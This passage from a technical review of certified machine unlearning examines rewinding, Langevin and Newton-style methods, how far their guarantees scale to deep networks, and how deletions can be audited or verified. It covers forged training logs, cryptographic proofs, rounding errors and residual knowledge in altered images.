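Mu and Klabjan tested rewinding on a small network trained on hospital records and on a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of 100 celebrities. They removed 1% to 2% of the data by deleting all the records of selected people, which is closer to real requests than deleting random images. They measured AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| ResNet-18 on faces | AUC on deleted people | AUC on test images | Attack that compares both models |
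|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.999 | 0.984 | – |
| Rewinding, 74% of steps repeated | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.721 |
| Retraining without noise | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.810 |

The rewound model performs worse than the retrained model on both the deleted people and the test images, so the noise has probably damaged the model in general. Mu and Klabjan count the lower scores on deleted people and against the attack as successes, but the goal is to match the retrained model.

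These runs have no proven ε. They used a fixed noise level of 0.01, and they trained on random batches, although the theorem requires the full dataset at each step. For the hospital records, Mu and Klabjan also calculated noise levels from the theorem, but they estimated G and L by sampling, which may underestimate the true maximums. A noise level of 0.01 would give ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ only if the Euclidean distance between the rewound and retrained networks, measured across all 11 million weights, were at most 0.0027.

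### What the strict definition requires of the checkpoint

As in the convex case, the model's full state can't be certified while the noise-free checkpoint stays on the server, but erasing it leaves no checkpoint to return to for the next deletion. Mu and Klabjan handle later requests by rerunning the unlearning algorithm on the smaller dataset, and the noise then has to cover all the records deleted so far.

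Mu and Klabjan show that, if the step size is below 1/L, an operator can compute the checkpoint later by running gradient descent backwards from the final weights, solving a convex problem for each step. This needs the final weights without noise, so the operator still has to keep a secret state.

A better repair would be to add the noise to the checkpoint before saving it, then continue training from the noisy version. If the noisy checkpoint is indistinguishable from a retrained system's checkpoint, everything the operator computes from it and the retain set is also indistinguishable from the retrained system's results. The final model then needs no further noise, and the certificate also covers the saved checkpoint.

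This would also require less noise, because the gap has not yet grown over the last K steps. In the example with T = 100 and K = 50, σ falls from 1.32 to 0.011. But the operator has to plan for deletions during training, set the noise according to the total number of records that may be deleted, and accept a reference with the same noise added at the same step. The gap would still grow exponentially with the number of steps before the checkpoint, and *Rewind-to-Delete* proves its theorem only for noise added at the end.

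### Noise throughout training

Langevin unlearning, the method of Chien, Wang and colleagues described earlier for convex models, adds noise to every step of training and unlearning. For non-convex losses, the argument is that the influence of a noisy process's starting point eventually fades. How long this takes depends on how easily the process moves from one valley of the loss to another.

Kramers' formula, a standard result from physics, gives the average crossing time in the two-valley example. With a step size of 0.1, a crossing takes roughly 7,000 steps when the noise per step is 0.1 and roughly 20 billion when it is 0.05.

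Noise can also help earlier, by affecting which valley training enters. At a noise level of 0.1, the model ends up in the right-hand valley 50.1% of the time with the deleted record and 49.9% of the time without it, so there is almost nothing to unlearn. At a level of 0.0001, the figures are about 99% and 1%, and no realistic amount of further training would make them nearly equal. In this example, the noise is useful only if it already hides the record during training, as in differential privacy.

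The theorem for non-convex losses requires a smooth loss with a known smoothness constant. It also requires the stable distribution that training approaches to satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, which rules out distributions whose parts are nearly disconnected. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that such requirements restrict the method mainly to smooth convex tasks such as logistic regression. Mu and Klabjan left the method out of their experiments because Chien and colleagues write that their non-convex bound "is not tight enough to be applied in practice".

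Continuing from the current noisy weights alone handles the saved state better than rewinding does. In principle, it gives a full-state certificate, as it does for convex losses, provided that the operator erases earlier weights and random seeds. For a neural network, it is hard to prove a useful ε in a reasonable number of steps.

### Newton updates for deep networks

A Newton update divides the gradient by the curvature, so the step becomes enormous where the curvature is near zero and moves towards a maximum of the loss where the curvature is negative. Binchi Zhang, Yushun Dong and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024, which Mu and Klabjan call the constrained Newton step. It keeps the weights inside a bounded set, adds a convex penalty to make the curvature positive, takes one Newton step and adds noise. According to Koloskova and colleagues, its proof requires a smooth loss and knowledge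 of the smallest curvature at a unique optimal model.

A short calculation shows how much the proof depends on those conditions. Let the weights lie in a ball of radius C, so that the old and new minima are at most 2C apart. Let μ be the smallest curvature of the retained loss at the old weights, λ the added penalty, and M the most that the curvature can change per unit of distance. After the Newton step, the distance to the new minimum is at most

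2C·(λ + MC)/(λ + μ).

If μ is negative, the bound is more than 2C for every allowed λ. Both models lie in the same ball, so they are already known to be at most 2C apart, and the noise has to be as large as if the operator had skipped the Newton step. The bound falls below 2C only if μ is greater than MC. In that case the loss is strongly convex everywhere within distance C of the old weights, so the network behaves like a convex model in that region.

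In the two-valley example, with θ kept between −1.5 and 1.5, the bound is about 20 without a penalty, and adding a penalty of any size cannot bring it below 3, the width of the interval. Mu and Klabjan also note that the constrained Newton step's guarantee does not improve as the dataset grows, whereas their own method's does.

The constrained Newton step, tested on the celebrity photographs with the same fixed noise of 0.01, lowered the AUC on the deleted people only from 0.9956 to 0.9949. A retrained model's AUC was 0.946, so the update had removed little of the deleted people's influence. These runs do not establish an ε either.

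The method needs the trained weights and their curvature, but a full-state certificate would require the operator to discard the noise-free weights and any curvature computed from them. A full curvature matrix for ResNet-18 would also have about 60 trillion distinct entries, so in practice the operator has to approximate it. A related method, Hessian-free unlearning, stores a vector for each training record instead of the matrix, which takes memory proportional to the number of records times the number of weights. The vectors that remain after a deletion still depend on a training path that the deleted record influenced.

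More recent second-order work still needs convexity. In Doikov and Koloskova's 2026 method, the bound on the number of steps grows without limit as the strength of the convex penalty approaches zero.

### Models trained on a sequence of tasks

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study models that learn one task after another. They allow the loss to curve downwards by a limited amount. During each new task, a penalty of strength λ keeps the model close to its previous weights. If the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the downward curvature, each training stage has a single minimum.

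The gradient-based method relies on new tasks gradually erasing old ones. Each task multiplies the influence of the previous weights by at most λ/(λ + μ), where μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.25, ten tasks reduce that influence to at most about 11%. With μ = −0.25, ten tasks could multiply it by about 18. The method allows a non-convex loss, but natural forgetting is guaranteed only where the loss is strongly convex.

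The operator publishes a noisy copy of the model but trains the next task from the noise-free one. The certificate therefore covers only the published output, even though the gradient-based method stores almost nothing besides the model.

### How large a certified network can be

| Family | Conditions | Reference | Noise | Saved state | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | Any loss, clipped steps | Retrained model after the same noisy steps | At every unlearning step | Current weights and retain set | 20,000 weights, or a similar head on a frozen ResNet-18 |
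| Noisy fine-tuning in blocks | True distance between models below an estimate | Retrained model after the same noisy steps | One block at a time | Current weights, retain set and distance estimate | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights |
| Rewinding | Smooth loss, bounded gradients, full-batch training | Learner on the retain set, with final noise | Once, growing exponentially with training length | Noise-free checkpoint and retain set | ResNet-18, without a proven ε |
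| Langevin unlearning | Smooth loss, isoperimetric condition, noisy training | Noisy training on the retain set | At every step of training and unlearning | Current noisy weights and retain set | Logistic regression |
| Constrained Newton step | Smooth loss, known smallest curvature, unique optimum | Retrained optimum with noise | Once | Trained weights and curvature information | ResNet-18, without a proven ε |

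The largest of these networks with an unconditional certificate has about 20,000 trainable weights. Its stated ε is 1, but the listed noise supports only an ε of about 6.6, which allows an observer to tell unlearned models from retrained ones most of the time. None of these methods has been shown to certify a network with millions of weights at ε = 1 unconditionally, since the tests at that scale rely either on an estimated distance or on noise that nobody has tied to a proven ε. Retraining and sharding avoid this limit but take more computation.

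Koloskova and colleagues name the number of weights as a main limitation of their noisy fine-tuning method, because at the same noise per weight, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of that number. Moving from 20,000 weights to the 11 million of ResNet-18 makes the vector about 23 times as long, and moving from 20,000 to a billion would make it about 220 times as long. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models and removing it afterwards, still presents noisy fine-tuning on the retain set as the way to certify non-convex networks.

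## Whether a certificate can be checked

An (ε, δ) certificate describes all the models an algorithm might produce, but a regulator or a person who has withdrawn their data sees only one. If an operator publishes a noisy mean of 0.5034, it could have come from the full 1,000 numbers or from the 999 left after a deletion. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neural networks have the same problem, because training with or without a record can produce the same weights. Nobody can therefore prove a deletion by inspecting a model.

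Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and present this as a refutation of approximate unlearning in general. Their argument refutes the view that a model has unlearned a record if its weights could have come from training without that record, since the operator might then comply by changing nothing. It does not refute the (ε, δ) definition, which already compares two procedures. They accept that certified methods have rigorous guarantees, but add that someone must verify that the operator ran the certified algorithm.

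### Forged training records

An operator could offer a training log as evidence. The log contains the weights saved at each step and the batch of records used to compute the next ones. A verifier repeats each step and checks that the result matches the next saved weights, within a small tolerance because different hardware rounds differently. If every step passes and no batch contains the deleted record, the model appears to have been trained without it.

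Thudi and colleagues show how to forge such a log. A training step uses only the batch's average gradient, so another batch with the same average gradient gives the same step. Suppose a model is estimating a mean and one batch contains 0.9 and 0.1. The numbers 0.4 and 0.6 have the same average, so the operator can log those instead. The saved weights don't change, so the log still passes even though it no longer contains 0.9.

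For neural networks, a training log can be forged by drawing many candidate batches at random and keeping the one that best reproduces the original step. This reportedly works on standard models and datasets. Such logs were designed to expose model thieves, who have only the final weights and would have to invent the whole training history. An operator who wants to fake a deletion already has a genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that used the record.

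The tolerance determines whether such forgeries are practical. A model that estimates a mean has one weight, so exact replacements are easy to find. In a network with 20,000 weights, the new batch has to match 20,000 numbers at once. A dataset of 50,000 records contains about 10³⁸⁶ batches of 128, but 20,000 numbers can have more than 10⁶⁰²⁰ patterns of plus and minus signs alone. An exact match is therefore very unlikely unless the data contains duplicates, and a forged step will normally leave a small error.

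A verifier who repeats the training on identical hardware, with the arithmetic done in the same order, could set the tolerance close to zero and reject most forgeries. The verifier could also make the operator commit to a random order of the records before training, because forgery requires choosing batches freely. Thudi and colleagues do not settle how large the tolerance should be, and they acknowledge that a forgery that passes one verification scheme may fail another.

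### Proofs that a procedure ran

Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which the operator supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran on particular data. A verifier can accept this proof without trusting the operator. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the dataset without revealing it, and then proves that the unlearner ran on that dataset without the deleted record. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several systems that attach such proofs to unlearning.

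The proof establishes which computation ran, but not that it achieves a given ε. For example, an operator could prove that it rewound a network to a checkpoint and added noise of 0.01, as in Mu and Klabjan's experiments, and the true ε would still be unknown. The proof also cannot show that the operator erased the old checkpoints, because it covers one computation and not every file on the server. A full-state certificate depends on that erasure, so anyone relying on it must still trust the operator to some extent.

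### Auditing as a guessing game

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* describes an experiment that can refute a claimed ε. The researchers split a pool of candidate records into groups. In each run, they train a model on the retain set and a randomly chosen half of the groups, then unlearn those groups. An attacker receives the unlearned model and guesses which groups the run used, but can decline to guess on some. If unlearning is perfect, the model contains no information about the choice, so half of the guesses are right on average.

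The attacker knows both algorithms, the starting weights and the order in which training shuffles the data, but not the noise. Two certified methods, clipped noisy fine-tuning and rewinding, keep their guarantees against this attacker. The attacker never sees the model from before the deletion, so the audit does not cover attacks that compare it with the unlearned model. To prepare, the attacker does runs with known choices and records the unlearned model's confidence on each candidate.

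The researchers then convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε. With six groups, there are 20 ways to choose three. If the certificate holds with δ = 0, the unlearned model for each choice is within ε of the same retrained model, so any two are within 2ε of each other. An attacker who sees the model can therefore identify the right choice with probability at most

e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 19).

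The attacker's success rate can be at most 5% at ε = 0 and 28% at ε = 1. If the attacker is right in all ten runs, the true success rate is at least 74% with 95% confidence, which requires an ε of at least 2.0. The paper gives 4.00 for this case, which is the bound on 2ε.

By this calculation, even perfect guessing with six groups and 100 runs establishes only that ε is at least 3.2. Using more groups allows a higher lower bound on ε, but each group is then smaller and harder to detect.

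### What the audit found

The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, to about 55% accuracy. The pool contained 4,500 images. For methods without a valid certificate, each image was its own group, and the attacker made 3,000 guesses in each of ten runs.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, images deleted at random | Lower bound on ε, images deleted from separate classes |
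|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update with noise | 142.5 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
| Alternating between the two | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 |

The Hessian-based method is a Newton-style update whose certificate, according to the paper, requires a convex loss. The researchers attribute the bound of 142.5 to the network's non-convex loss. However, the test also used a fixed noise level of 0.001 that was not derived from a target ε. Raising the noise to 0.005 reduced the bound from 142.5 to 28.5 and test accuracy from 51% to 42%. At 0.01, the bound was 0.2 and accuracy was 19%.

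A bound of 142.5 corresponds to an attacker who is right on about 72% of 3,000 guesses, not necessarily one who can identify every deleted image. For a single image, 72% accuracy would rule out only values of ε below about 0.5. The bound is much higher here because the certificate covers deleting 2,250 images at once, and a small advantage on each image adds up.

The researchers tested the certified methods on six groups of 750 images. For clipped noisy fine-tuning, the audit's lower bound on ε was about 0 at every setting, including one with a nominal ε of 100,000. The test could not have given a bound above 3.2, far below 100,000, but the result does show that the guesses were not detectably better than chance. Noise may explain this even at the weakest setting, because the method had shrunk the weight vector to a length of at most 0.225, while the noise added at each step to the network's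 roughly 270,000 weights had a length of about 0.5. Anastasia Koloskova co-authored both this method and the audit.

Rewinding also had small bounds. But with the full-dataset training steps that its theorem requires, the network reached only about 4% accuracy, so it had learned little that it could forget.

### Why a low bound does not confirm a certificate

A low bound may only mean that the attack was weak. Raising the loss on the forget set has no guarantee for either text or images, but when the researchers tested it, the bound was 0.17 on a language model trained on Shakespeare and about 80 on images. They also tested clipped noisy fine-tuning with far too little noise for any useful certificate, and one form of the attack gave a bound of only 0.11 immediately after the first noisy step. In all these tests the attacker looked only at the model's outputs on candidate records, while the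 certificate also covers the weights.

To find out how much the audit misses, the researchers used simple convex models and let the attacker read the weights. They compared a real deletion request with an empty one, as Sekhari and colleagues' definition does, so they did not need to halve the bound and could include δ. The table shows the better-established of their two attacks.

| Nominal ε | Bound for a Newton update on a cubic loss | Bound for clipping and noise on linear regression |
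|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

The highest bound this attack could reach was about 10.2. The researchers chose the data to make the deletion as visible as possible, yet in the cubic example the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights was still only 22% of what the theorem allows. In a logistic example, the figure was about 0.003% and the audit's bound was 0. A low bound can therefore also mean that the theorem requires much more noise than is necessary for the dataset. One weakness of these tests is that the researchers drew the test points from normal distributions fitted to 50 models on each side instead of training new models.

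The main audit assumes δ = 0, but certificates based on Gaussian noise have a positive δ. Strictly speaking, the audit's large bounds therefore refute only certificates with δ = 0. The paper also tries to include δ, but does so by multiplying it by the number of possible sets of guesses. In the image tests that number has about 2,000 digits, so the result is useless.

Comparing the attacker's success with what a retrained model would allow avoids this problem. A retrained model has seen none of the candidates, so guesses based on it reach a given score only by luck, with some probability β. If the certificate holds, guesses based on the unlearned model reach that score with probability at most e^ε·β + δ. For a score of 72% on 3,000 random guesses, β is below 10⁻¹²⁰. If the attacker regularly scores that high, a δ of 10⁻⁵ hardly changes the conclusion.

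The audit does not test the saved state, because the attacker sees only the unlearned model's outputs. An operator could keep the original weights on the server and get the same audit result. The same game could test a full-state certificate if the attacker also received the saved files. For rewinding, those files would include a noise-free checkpoint.

A person who has withdrawn their data cannot carry out this audit on a deployed service. With six groups, it takes 1,000 training runs to prepare the attack and 100 more to test it, each lasting 45 minutes to an hour. The audit also tests the algorithm in a laboratory, so it cannot show what an operator did after a particular request.

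### Rounding errors

Unlearning certificates treat weights as exact numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, subtracting 0.03 from 1,000,000 gives 1,000,000. If a system deleted 1,000 records worth 0.03 each from this total, one at a time, the total would end up 30 too high even though the deletion code ran correctly each time.

Zhao and colleagues propose checking the actual weights just before release. If a method already limits some quantity, such as the leftover gradient in Guo and colleagues' method, the check computes an upper bound on that quantity, including every rounding error, and the model passes only if the bound is within the method's threshold. Alternatively, the check can bound the distance between the computed weights and the exact retrained ones.

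For ridge regression, the exact weights θ solve Hθ = B, where H and B are totals computed from the retained records. Let θ̃ be the computed weights and P an approximate inverse of H. As long as PH is close enough to the identity matrix I, the distance from θ̃ to θ is at most

‖P(B − Hθ̃)‖ / (1 − ‖I − PH‖).

Suppose the equation is 3θ = 1.5 and the computer returns 0.5001. With P = 0.333, the formula gives 0.0000999/0.999 = 0.0001, which is exactly the error. The check does not need the true solution, and it rounds its calculations upwards so the limit remains valid. For other strongly convex losses, it limits the error by dividing the length of the gradient at the computed weights by the smallest curvature.

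A long series of deletions is harder to check because the stored H and B drift from the true totals. The computed weights may then solve the stored equation perfectly and still be wrong. In a stress test with 9,000 models and 32-bit totals, Zhao and colleagues required the weights to be within 0.1% of the exact retrained ones. All 7,293 models that met this requirement passed a check against the stored equation, but so did 1,703 models that missed the requirement.

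The new check approved none of those 1,703. It tracks the possible drift after every deletion, and at first it approved only 66% of the models that met the requirement. A version that rebuilds its evidence at each release approved 99.97% and took less time in total. When the totals were stored in 64-bit arithmetic, all 9,000 models met the requirement and the new check approved them all, so storing more digits is the simplest remedy.

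The format of the released weights can also be too coarse. In one test, no set of weights in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, could come within 0.1% of the exact solution, though weights in FP16, another 16-bit format, could.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the check to four published methods without changing how they delete data.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Newton update with an error budget (Guo and colleagues) | Over three series of deletions, the check called for retraining 0, 2 and 4 requests earlier than the original software |
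| Newton update with noise added to the weights | In 32-bit arithmetic, the weights were at most 87% as far from the retrained ones as the noise was set to hide |
| ScaleGUN, for models of graph data | All 15 certificates held, using at most 1.3% of the error budget |
| CEU, which removes links from graph data | The weights were typically 8.9% away from the retrained ones, against a chosen tolerance of 0.1% |

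The CEU result does not refute CEU's certificate, because Zhao and colleagues chose the 0.1% tolerance themselves and CEU's guarantee relies on noise to hide a larger gap. In the other three cases, rounding made little practical difference.

The check has a narrower purpose than an audit or a cryptographic proof, because it is meant for an operator who already knows which computation ran. It only bounds a distance, so the operator must add suitable noise to get a privacy guarantee. Computers round that noise too, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which finite precision broke differential privacy guarantees. The version that tracks a series of deletions covers only a ridge regression layer on top of a frozen network, so it cannot check a network whose weights all change.

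### Recognising altered copies of deleted images

*The Unseen Threat* reports another way unlearned models can differ from retrained ones. The researchers deleted half the images in one class from an image classifier, then made 100 copies of each deleted image with slight random noise added. They compared how often the unlearned model and a retrained one labelled these copies correctly. They call the ratio of the two rates residual knowledge, and a ratio above 1 means the unlearned model labels the copies correctly more often.

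On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted images showed residual knowledge under alterations of size about 0.03, which are too small for a person to notice. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio close to that of the original model. Some methods that act directly on the forget set pushed the ratio below 1 even for unaltered images, meaning they made the model worse on those images than retraining would.

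A certificate covers anything computed from the released model, as the paper notes, and that includes the model's labels for altered images. If retrained models recognise an altered image 50% of the time, then at ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, unlearned models can recognise it at most 55% of the time. The paper nevertheless argues that certificates do not naturally extend to altered images and that some disagreement is inevitable when inputs have many dimensions.

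The proof that disagreement is inevitable contains a mistake. It starts from the correct result that the unlearned and retrained models' likelihoods differ by a factor of more than e^(2ε) with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), but then treats this upper bound as the actual probability. Exact retraining is a counterexample, since it satisfies a certificate for every ε and δ, yet no altered image can reveal whether a model came from the unlearner or from retraining.

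The measured ratio also compares one unlearned model with one retrained model. Two models retrained on the same data would also disagree on some altered images, so a ratio above 1 for a single pair does not violate a certificate. Most of the methods tested have no certificate, and those that do were mostly tested on deep networks, where their theorems give no useful ε.

The experiment is more useful as an additional audit, because altered copies give an attacker more evidence. If unlearned models recognised a copy 1.15 times as often as retrained ones, averaged over many training runs, this would refute any certificate with ε below 0.14 and a negligible δ. A certificate at ε = 5 allows a ratio of up to 148. The paper's example is a customer who leaves a payment system based on face recognition. Under a certificate this weak, the system might still accept an altered photograph of that customer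 that a retrained system would almost always reject.
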